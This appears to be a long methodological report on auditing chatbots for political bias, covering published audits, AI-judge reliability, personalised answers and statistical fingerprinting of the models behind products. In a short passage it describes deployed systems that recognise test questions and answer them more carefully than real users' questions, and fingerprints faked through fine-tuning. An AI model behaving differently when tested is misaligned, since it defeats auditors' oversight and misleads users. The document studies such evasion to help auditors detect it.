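In the best-known audit of 2026, the Washington Post put 30 of Westwood and Hall's questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter labelled every answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and only right-leaning ones once. The share of left-only answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers. It was also the only model to offer an argument for conquering new territory to get resources.

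Thirty questions are too few for a ranking this fine. Claude and Grok differ by a single question. If the 30 are a sample of all the questions the Post might have asked, GPT-5.5's true share could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. That whole range is still far from Gemini's share, so the broad contrast holds for this set-up.

The LessWrong essay shows how much the results depended on the set-up. Its author repeated the test on two of the models, asking each question five times and removing features of the Post's method one after another. The table gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

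| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The author roughly reproduced the Post's numbers using its full prompt, so the original result was not due to chance. A 30-word limit leaves a model little room to present a second side. Other parts of the prompt also mattered, for less obvious reasons. The Post had told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word *essay* encouraged them to argue one side, although the differences behind that idea were within the margin of error.

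The last step in the table is more debatable. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed 11 of the 30, including the one about conquest. An auditor can reasonably decline to call a model left-wing for opposing a war of conquest that most Republicans would also oppose. But the rule also uses public opinion to define which disputes are live, and an auditor who adopts it should say so beforehand.

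The replication also doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is free of political slant. When AI judges rescored the last set of answers more strictly, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's answers failed to give right-leaning arguments real substance. A chatbot can mention both sides and still favor one, which a count of "both" answers would miss.

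The two figures for GPT-5.5, 80% and 15.8%, are best read as measuring different things. One covers very short replies to a list that includes some extreme proposals, and the other covers replies of ordinary length about disputes that divide the American public. The newspaper's chatbot appears in a small box on a homepage, and its vendor may well have told it to be brief. If so, a test with a word limit would be closer to what readers see than the essay suggests.

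In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left more often than right. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a different result from researchers who asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers tilted mainly to the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left. The difference could come from the questions, the scoring or the version of Grok. It could also come from the subject matter, since The Decoder notes that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights while answering many other questions from the left, a variation that an overall score hides.

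### What counts as neutral

Hall told Schaul that a chatbot can simply answer factual questions, such as the speed of light, but that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. The rent cap question involves both evidence on whether earlier caps elsewhere reduced building and a value judgment about whether to accept less building in return for stable rents. An auditor can score the chatbot's handling of the evidence for accuracy and its handling of the value judgment for balance. This takes more work than giving the whole answer one score, but it avoids treating a correct statistic as propaganda.

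Some scholars reject neutrality as a goal. Schaul reports the argument that a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who studies technology and political polarisation, told Schaul that neutrality is "only one of the values that we actually care about" and that harm to vulnerable people worries her more. These are good reasons for an auditor to publish its standard, but they don't make measurement pointless. If the newspaper has promised to give readers both sides of every ballot measure, the tenants' group can hold the chatbot to that promise, whatever the group thinks of neutrality in general.

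The group also has a stake in the result, so it could ask a landlords' association to write half of the prompts and agree on the scoring rules before testing starts. If the association refuses, the group's next best option is to publish the prompts, the rules and every answer.

### Checking an AI judge

Scoring 400 answers by hand is slow, so most auditors now use a language model to do it. They usually check the model by comparing its labels with a person's. The Post asked each question five times and had an OpenAI model label the repeats, after finding that the model's labels agreed with the reporter's in 98% of cases.

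Figures like this can overstate the judge's accuracy. If a reporter has labelled 80% of one model's answers "left only", a judge that gave every answer that label without reading it would agree with the reporter 80% of the time. An auditor should report agreement for each label separately, or use a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

Very short answers are also easier to label. In the LessWrong replication, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but a second judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with only about 85% of Sol's labels on the new answers. Most of the disagreements were over answers without a word limit that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Fable 5 counted some of these as presenting both sides. The judges applied different standards for what counts as presenting a side, so repeating the labeling would not have resolved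 the disagreement.

Anthropic ran into something similar when it had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If the newspaper's chatbot wrote the letter against the rent cap in full but answered the request for the opposite letter with a polite overview of the debate, a judge that looks at tone would rate the pair even-handed. The scoring rules have to state that a balanced non-answer to one side counts as less help.

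Two judges can also share a lean, in which case their agreement proves very little. If both treat a mildly left-wing answer as the centre, both will rate a chatbot that gives such answers as neutral. The most direct check is to have people from both parties label a sample of the answers. An auditor can also have the same judge score two sets of answers and subtract one average from the other, which cancels out the judge's lean as long as it is the same for both sets.

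### Voting advice with a known right answer

In October 2025, shortly before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority tested chatbots using invented voters with known opinions, a method that largely avoids the argument about neutrality. It built the voter profiles from established Dutch voting aids, websites that compare a user's views with the parties' programmes, and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, according to Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*. The authority used 1,500 profiles and asked the chatbots to name the three best-matching parties, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

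The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in *AP warns* (2025) that either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one of the chatbots. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a paragraph, because the CDA is the correct match for a voter who agrees with it on everything, and the chatbots mostly failed to name it.

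A single slant score can hide biases in opposite directions. DutchNews.nl reported in *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) that chatbots ranked the far-right PVV first about 30% of the time and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first about 25% of the time. These results largely cancel out on a left–right scale, so an auditor who averaged them might have declared the chatbots balanced while they were sending centrist voters to the far right and the left. The privacy authority blamed unverifiable training data and wrong or outdated web pages. The chatbots may also have favoured the parties that people write about most, which would be a bias towards fame rather than ideology.

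The method doesn't apply directly to a rent cap, where there are only two choices and no programme to match. A version of it might work for a local council election. For each candidate, testers could describe a voter who agrees with that candidate and count how often the newspaper's chatbot picks the matching candidate.

### Slant in the citations

A chatbot's citations can be politically slanted even when its own wording is even-handed. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, put election prompts to seven chatbots. It checked whether the answers cited any of 12 sites that resemble local newspapers but have partisan backers, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News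 Sites* (2026).

ChatGPT had the highest rate, 70.8% (17 of 24 answers), and Grok the lowest, 29.2% (7 of 24). This gap suggests a real difference between the two, but 24 answers per chatbot are too few to rank the five in between. NewsGuard also built the prompts around the 12 sites, so chatbots would probably mention those sites less often when answering an ordinary election question.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap could reflect political slant, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so a search tool with no slant would also cite them more often. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would have to compare the citations with what was available to cite. This is nearly impossible for the open web but quite easy for a newspaper's chatbot with a closed collection of 12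 items on the rent cap.

NewsGuard has a commercial stake in the subject, since it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But others can easily check the count, because an answer either links to a particular site or doesn't.

### One question in 160 people's accounts

All these tests treat a chatbot as though it gave everyone the same answer, but many products now remember their users. As *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes, ChatGPT keeps users' opinions and preferences through its memory and custom instructions. It can draw on them when someone asks about an election.

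Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy measured the effect in real accounts during the last four days before the midterms (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The participants first answered questions about their own politics, and the researchers never passed those answers on to ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their accounts. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the administration's record or local election news, and others asked for voting advice, such as whom to support in the Texas race if the cost of living matters most.

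The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so some difference between a personalised answer and an ordinary one would appear by chance. The two ordinary answers show how much:

effect of memory = average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − average gap between two memory-off answers

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. Memory changed the ratings by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The evidence that memory changed the slant is very strong (p < 0.001), but the evidence that it moved answers towards the participant's party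 is weaker (p < 0.05).

The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Sources and tone hardly differed, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

These effects are small, and few participants would have noticed them. The figures are also preliminary and come from 160 people who were willing to install a research extension. The true effect of personalisation could be larger because, as the Princeton researchers point out, the model can often still access a user's full name and approximate location when memory is off. Even so, this is the most realistic of the recent audits, and its design accounts for the judges' own lean, which affects the ratings of answers with and without memory alike.

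An audit from a single new account would have missed all of this. An audit that averaged the answers over all users would have missed it too, because answers that moved left for Democrats would offset answers that moved right for Republicans. Researchers at MIT are also studying how election answers vary from user to user, but they told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

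A newspaper's chatbot that works without a login has less information to store about each reader, but it may still receive the reader's location, and the software might pass along a subscriber's reading history. The tenants' group should therefore recruit testers in several neighbourhoods, with and without subscriptions, and record who asked each question.

### The model or the product

The Princeton audit also stands out because it tested the product people use. The Post sent its questions through an API with its own system prompt, so it tested the models behind the chatbots. Anthropic's spokesman objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use the company's products. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic says in its *Election safeguards update* that its system prompts include explicit instructions on political neutrality in every Claude.ai conversation, and the Post's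 prompt had no such instructions.

The same problem makes the result for Arya hard to interpret. Gab has previously written its politics into Arya's system prompt. If the Post's prompt replaced Gab's, the finding that a chatbot built on "conservative principles" leans left may describe the underlying model rather than what Gab's users read.

Companies have been making this objection for years. When journalists tested Meta's Llama 2 on election questions in 2024, a Meta spokesman replied that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that the public product, Meta AI, mostly sent users to official sources. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that, when asked how Meta advised developers who put Llama 2 into their own products, the spokesman pointed to a responsible use guide, which didn't mention elections. A vendor that builds a chatbot like the newspaper's uses the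 developer model and gets none of the safeguards Meta adds to its own app, so the newspaper's readers would learn very little from an audit of Meta AI.

Neither the Dutch authority's announcement nor Novaknown's account of NewsGuard's test specifies whether the testers used apps or APIs. Auditors should always report which they used, along with the date, account type and settings.

Hardly anyone has audited white-label products. The Post, the Dutch authority and the Princeton researchers tested well-known general-purpose models or chatbots, plus Arya. NewsGuard included Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, both of which use other companies' models but are famous products with large staffs. Two of the seven chatbots in Brookings' questionnaire audit were overtly political. Reporters put seven questions to Truth Search AI and to Perplexity's own site. That comparison is still closer to what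 the tenants' group needs than any of these larger audits, though the reporters did not repeat the questions or score the answers.

### When the product changes or the testers stand out

A live chatbot can change during an audit. States United, an American group that works on elections, was testing Google's AI answers when, around February 2, 2026, plain lists of links replaced many of the written summaries. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that the change was uneven and more pronounced for election questions. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard warns that anyone repeating its audits weeks later will probably get different answers, because of new reporting and differences in subscription tier, location and language.

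This makes it hard to settle a dispute by repeating the test. Google and OpenAI both told Schaul that they couldn't reproduce the Post's findings, and the newspaper's vendor could say the same to the tenants' group in good faith. The group can protect itself by sending the two prompts of a pair within minutes of each other, so that an update affects both. It can also save each full answer with the time and a screen recording. To track changes over months, it would have to send the same questions at regular intervals, as *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) did.

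The newspaper's terms of use may also forbid automated questions, and its vendor can block a computer that sends hundreds of them. Researchers may have a legal right to continue, depending on the country and the product. Volunteers who type the questions by hand are slower but much less likely to break such a rule, and 20 of them could send the 400 prompts in an evening or two.

A deployer could use software that recognises test questions and answers them more carefully than readers' questions. Audit traffic tends to look unusual, especially when the wording comes from a published test. An audit could also mislead without anyone intending it, if the vendor tuned the model on a public set of paired prompts to make it fairer but improved it mainly on those prompts. In both cases, the audit would find no slant while readers still got slanted answers.

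No black-box test can completely rule out special treatment of testers. The tenants' group could make it less likely by writing fresh questions in the way its neighbours talk and having volunteers ask them among ordinary questions about football and bin collections. It could then send the same questions from a script, if the terms allow, and compare the answers. If only the volunteers' answers lean against the cap, special treatment would be one explanation, but the group would first have to check whether the volunteers' locations, accounts or earlier questions caused the difference.

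## Tracing a slant to the model, the prompt or the sources

Suppose the tenants' group tests the newspaper's chatbot and finds that it argues against the rent cap. The newspaper replies that it bought the chatbot ready-made. The vendor replies that every language model has some political slant. The group can't tell whether either is right, because its score measures only the finished answers.

To find the cause of a slant, an auditor first identifies the chatbot's base model, then puts the same political questions to the chatbot and to a reference model. The reference model is either an untouched copy of the base model or the base model reached through the developer's official endpoint (the address where software sends requests to a hosted model). Any slant the two share probably comes from the developer, and any difference between them arose downstream of the developer. If the auditor misidentifies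 the base model, they would blame the vendor or the newspaper for a difference between two developers' models.

### Testing whether two systems run the same model

Two copies of one model will usually word their answers differently, so comparing single answers proves very little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the problem into a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for judging whether two batches of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems, several times each and with the same settings, and collects two sets of answers. The next step is to take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. That gives a similarity for each pair, and from the averages comes a distance between the sets:

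distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from one model, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. If the similarities are 0.30 within A, 0.32 within B and 0.22 between them, the distance is 0.18.

Chance alone will produce some distance. To find out how much, the auditor can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating the process perhaps a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the systems differ, accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none.

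In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. It told different models apart every time, except for close relatives within the Llama family, which it distinguished about three times in four.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

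A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. The company might have compressed the model, misconfigured it or supplied a different one. The Llama results also show that a reference copy rented from a cloud company may itself be altered, so with an open-weight model it is safer to run the developer's published weights as the reference.

The same test can compare a chatbot's current answers with its past ones. The tenants' group could save a set of answers today and repeat the prompts a week before the ballot. That would show whether somebody had changed the product, even if the group didn't know which base model it uses.

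### Resellers that may not supply the model they name

A vendor can misidentify its base model without knowing it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting how they get that access, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

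The researchers bought access to 24 endpoints from three popular services and tested them with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 matched a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model.

That figure probably overstates the cheating. In four of the eleven mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. But in *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried it on 16 honest endpoints, and it wrongly flagged five.

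All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's official endpoint. A product could therefore pass an identity check and still give political answers very unlike those of its reference model.

If the newspaper's vendor had bought its model from a service like these, the model name in its records could lead the auditor to use the wrong reference model, and neither the vendor nor the newspaper would know.

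### Cheaper and sturdier fingerprints

In this field, a fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that other models rarely reproduce. Most of the methods published in 2026 rely on patterns that are easy to collect.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks models for a one-word answer to a request for a random number from 1 to 100, a colour, an animal or a coin flip. Models are very bad at choosing randomly. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53. Bruckner collected answers from 165 models in four languages for less than $35 in total. The answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were about as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

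Fang and colleagues use facts at the edge of what a model knows, such as the boiling point of an obscure chemical. Nearly all models know that water boils at 100°C, and on very obscure questions a model guesses differently each time. Between these extremes are questions that one model consistently answers the same way, sometimes wrongly, while other models answer differently. The auditor counts how often the suspect endpoint disagrees with the recorded answers and compares this with how often the official endpoint disagrees with itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was 4.3% at the official endpoint and 47.9% at one reseller.

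In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run their own copy of the model a company claims to use and calculate how improbable each of the company's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest companies use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less improbable, so the method first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level. This can catch a company that sends only a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model.

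Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, a method that checks which model is answering by asking for random digits and strings. The auditor can use a small trial on known models to work out in advance how many queries the audit will need. IRIS can also identify a substitute model and estimate its share of the traffic, to within about four percentage points if the substitute is already in the auditor's library.

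The table gives each group's own results. All five methods work from ordinary text answers.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | Errors | Cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | A reference model to sample, at the same settings | Caught a median of 77% of altered versions, with false alarms set at 5% | Under $1 |
| Single words (Bruckner) | A trusted endpoint of the claimed model | Wrong about 9.5% of the time with 240 queries, 7.3% with the full set | At most a few cents for 240 queries |
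| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | The official endpoint | Caught 155 of 155 swaps for a cheaper or similarly priced model; no false alarms in 16 trials | Up to $0.67, after set-up |
| Improbable answers (Mei and colleagues) | The model's weights and a graphics processor | False alarms at or below 6.9%; caught a 10% diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16, plus 2–8 minutes of computing |
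| Random strings (Zhang, Zhang and Qin) | A trusted endpoint and samples from likely substitutes | False alarms 1.7%; caught a 30% diversion 85% of the time | 80 queries |

The error rates aren't directly comparable, since each group chose which models and what kind of cheating to test. The 85% in the last row also leaves out 54 of the 272 model pairs because the models in them were too alike to test reliably. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, but access may be, because the tenants' group would need weights or an official endpoint for a model whose name it doesn't know.

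### What a system prompt or fine-tuning does to these tests

These methods were mostly designed to catch dishonest resellers that promise one model and deliver another. A branded chatbot, however, is deliberately made to differ from its base model. To trace a slant, an auditor needs a test that can identify the underlying model regardless of the newspaper's prompt, and most of the methods do this badly.

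Fang and colleagues gave five models the sort of settings a product might have, such as a customer-support role, a company policy or retrieved documents. They ran 30 trials in which the endpoint really was the claimed model, so every alarm was a false one. The equality test raised 29. ZeroPrint, a method introduced in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), raised 23, LLMmap 19 and IRIS six. Fang and colleagues' own method raised none, and it still caught all 60 substitutions in the same experiment. (So did the equality test, but that means little for a test that flags nearly everything.)

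People who invent a method tend to find that it performs best. Not all of the false alarms came from prompts. The equality test flagged four of the five models even when they had no role prompt and the researchers had turned off random variation in wording. The test reacts to any change in the answers, as Gao and colleagues intended. A user of the newspaper's chatbot can't turn off this variation, so an outsider would often get a meaningless alarm.

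The likelihood method has the same weakness. Mei and colleagues included a default system prompt among the variations it should tolerate, but it still flagged one real endpoint that openly added its own prompt. It did so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

The obscure-fact method looks the most promising for chatbots with long prompts. It correctly identified models behind three coding assistants, one of which adds about 30 kilobytes of its own instructions, but it failed when a prompt told one model to give approximate answers. It might also fail on the newspaper's chatbot, since a product that answers only from the newspaper's archive may refuse to discuss boiling points.

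Fine-tuning makes the underlying model even harder to identify. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia, a task unrelated to the training. After only one pass through the code examples, their test detected the change more than half the time. Such a test could expose a vendor that falsely claims to use an unmodified model, but it doesn't help an auditor distinguish a retrained Llama from some other model.

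A retrained model sometimes still resembles the family it came from. Bruckner found that Cogito v2.1, which its maker trained from a DeepSeek model, was still closest to DeepSeek's own models. But Nvidia's Nemotron Super, derived from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Across the whole collection, a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing. The method is therefore much better than chance, but an auditor who relied on it would name the wrong family in about four cases out of ten. Fang and colleagues' robustness tests cover prompts, compression and the passage of time but not fine-tuning. Their method might well recognise a retrained model, because training on a few thousand political examples would leave most of the model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged. For the same reason, a match would be no evidence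 that the vendor had left the model's politics unchanged.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, ask the more useful question of whether one model descends from another. They compare the similarity between the suspect model and its possible parent with the similarity among unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models their test identified as descendants were correctly identified, and the test found 80% to 90% of the actual descendants. The largest model tested was half the size of Llama 3 8B, so these figures may not hold for the models vendors use today. *Stemma* (2026) defines the problem much as the newspaper would encounter it, with a derived model running inside a product whose set-up is unknown. Its method requires the possible parent's probabilities for each next word, which an auditor can get if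 that model's weights are open, and assumes that nobody has adapted the product to evade the test.

That assumption won't always hold. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which fine-tuning allowed a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. Even without deception, error rates from simpler set-ups can't be assumed to apply to the newspaper's chatbot, which combines a prompt, fine-tuning and a closed collection of articles. Checking a base model the vendor has named is easier than identifying an unknown one, because the auditor needs only one reference model. In either case, any finding about the layers should state that it depends on having identified the base model correctly.

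### Comparing the chatbot with its reference model

Suppose the vendor names its base model, the fingerprints are consistent with that, and the newspaper lets an auditor rebuild the chatbot one layer at a time. The auditor puts the same questions about the rent cap to every version. This invented example scores each answer from −3 (strongly for the cap) to +3 (strongly against it):

| Version | Average score |
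|---|---|
| Base model alone | −0.6 |
| Base model with the newspaper's prompt | −0.1 |
| Base model with the prompt and the source filter | +0.8 |
| Live chatbot | +0.9 |

The vendor was right that its base model leans, but the base model leans towards the cap. The chatbot's slant is 0.9, a change of 1.5 from the base model.

In the table, the prompt moved the score by 0.5 and the filter, which restricts the chatbot to the newspaper's archive, moved it by 0.9. The remaining 0.1 may come from things the rebuilt version lacks, such as the vendor's fine-tuning, its hidden instructions and the interface, or from chance.

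The auditor could just as well have added the filter first. Suppose the base model with the filter and no prompt scores +0.6. The filter's share is then 1.2, and adding the prompt raises the score from +0.6 to +0.8, so the prompt's share is only 0.2. The newspaper's prompt now looks less than half as important as before, even though the chatbot is the same.

This happens because the two layers overlap. The prompt might tell the chatbot to consider the effect on local builders, while the editorials mention builders constantly. Either layer alone would bring builders into the answer, so whichever is added second changes it less. Layers can also strengthen each other, for instance if the prompt tells the model to follow its sources closely. In that case, the layer added second is credited with the larger share of the slant.

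A common way to settle the order is to average over all of them:

prompt's share = (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35

filter's share = (0.9 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 1.05

Together these make 1.4, the full distance from −0.6 to +0.8. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the layers alike and divides the whole distance among them, but its rule for dividing the overlap doesn't show which layer caused it. Each added layer also doubles the number of chatbot versions required, from four for two layers to eight for three and sixteen for four.

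Practical questions can often be answered without the average. If the newspaper deleted only its prompt, the score would fall only slightly, from +0.8 to +0.6. If it removed the filter and kept the prompt, the score would fall to −0.1. An auditor should therefore publish the score of every version, so that a reader who dislikes the averaging rule can ignore it.

The tenants' group can't build the versions in between, so it can compare only the two scores, −0.6 and +0.9, and only if it has found the right base model. From these it can conclude that something downstream moved the answers 1.5 points against the cap, but not whether the newspaper or the vendor did it.

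The group could still make a rough guess about the sources. The chatbot links to the articles it cites, so the group could paste those articles into the reference model's prompt and ask the questions again. If the score rose to about +0.6, the editorials alone would be enough to produce most of the slant. This wouldn't prove that they produce it in the live product, where other instructions may also affect the answers, but it would give the newspaper a specific finding to respond to.

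An auditor should also test the reference model under conditions comparable to the chatbot's. If the newspaper's chatbot gives three-sentence answers, the auditor should ask the reference model for three sentences too, because a length limit can change how often a model presents both sides. The auditor should include that request in the published method, since it is itself a small system prompt.

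### How many answers the comparison takes

Every score in the example is an average of answers that vary, so a small gap between two versions may be nothing but chance. The usual target is an 80% probability of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference *d* between two systems whose scores have standard deviation *s*, the auditor needs:

answers per system = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

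Detecting a difference of 0.2, which is the prompt's share of the slant when it is counted second, takes about 392 answers from each system. This assumes a standard deviation of 1, a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The last two give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the calculation, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392. Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed, so detecting the leftover 0.1 would take about 1,568 from each system.

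The formula assumes independent answers, and repeated answers to one question are not independent. Suppose the auditor asks 40 questions ten times each. That makes 400 answers per system, which looks like enough. But if two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, meaning that half of all the variation comes from the choice of question, the real value of the sample is much smaller:

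effective answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation) = 400 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 73

With 73 effective answers per system, the smallest difference the auditor can reliably detect is about 0.46. Repeating the questions more times hardly helps, because 40 questions with this correlation never give more information than 80 independent answers.

Asking both systems the same questions recovers much of the precision lost by repeating questions. A question about landlords' profits, for example, may draw harsh answers from both the base model and the chatbot. That shared harshness disappears if the auditor subtracts one system's average from the other's on each question before averaging over the questions. In the best case, each question shifts both systems' answers by the same amount, so all the variation between questions cancels out and the auditor can detect a difference of 0.14 with the 40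 questions and ten repeats of each.

In real systems, the source filter will probably matter more for questions the editorials cover than for those they don't, so the gap between the systems will vary by question. If the gap's standard deviation across questions is 0.5, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.26. Spreading the same 400 answers over 80 questions, with five repeats each, lowers it to 0.21.

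The original 40 questions are plenty for the tenants' group, which is measuring a gap of 1.5. An auditor inside the newspaper needs to write at least 80 to show that the prompt matters even after the filter.

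## What documents, logs and inside access can show

People at the newspaper and the vendor could look up what the tenants' group has to infer from the chatbot's answers. If someone told the chatbot to consider the effect of a rent cap on local builders, that instruction is in the system prompt, where anyone who can open the settings can read it. Documents can also reveal intent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that tests of a system's outputs can't establish what its makers meant to do or whether they followed good practice.

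The table lists the main records an auditor might ask for in the newspaper's case.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The newspaper; the vendor for any text it added | Whether anyone told the chatbot to favour a side | How far the instruction changed the answers |
| Source filter and search records | The newspaper has the list; the vendor's software has the searches | Which articles the chatbot could use, and which it passed over | Whether other articles would have changed the answer |
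| Fine-tuning data | The vendor | Whether the examples took a side | What the model learned from them |
| Version history | Each company, for its own layer | What changed before a disputed answer, and who approved it | Whether the change caused the answer |
| Conversation logs | The vendor, and perhaps the newspaper | How many readers asked about the cap, and what the chatbot told them | Whether anyone changed their mind |
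| Weights | The vendor; the developer published the original ones | Whether the vendor altered the model | Who wanted the alteration, and why |

Fine-tuning data is only partial evidence of how a model behaves. Cen and Alur note that the same training data can produce very different behavior, depending on the rest of the training process. Business examples that never mention housing can also shift the political slant of a model's answers. A dataset that looks neutral therefore doesn't clear the vendor, though 300 training examples hostile to rent control would be strong evidence against the vendor.

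Weights are useful mainly because an auditor can run them. With the weights, prompt and archive, the auditor can build versions of the chatbot that include only some of its layers, and use them to work out how much each layer contributes to a slant. Conversation logs can help show whether the chatbot treats testers differently, which no outside test can fully settle. The auditor can compare the answers the tenants' volunteers received with those ordinary readers received to similar questions.

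### Confidential review of system prompts

A deployer that won't publish its prompt might still let an auditor check it. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch. The auditors would keep the text confidential and certify prompts that met a common standard. A company whose prompt failed would get a detailed report and advice on fixing it, and the public could look up which products were certified.

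The auditors would apply eight criteria: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for users' choices (including freedom from manipulation), handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness and neutrality. Lin and colleagues tie each one to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The auditors would mark individual instructions +1 if they protect users and −1 if they work against them. For example, "NEVER lie or make things up" gets +1 for truthfulness, while an instruction never to admit to being an AI gets −1 for openness.

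Lin and colleagues took leaked or published prompts for 88 products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants, from six public collections. No company submitted a prompt for the trial. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. A −1 label required all three experts to agree, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

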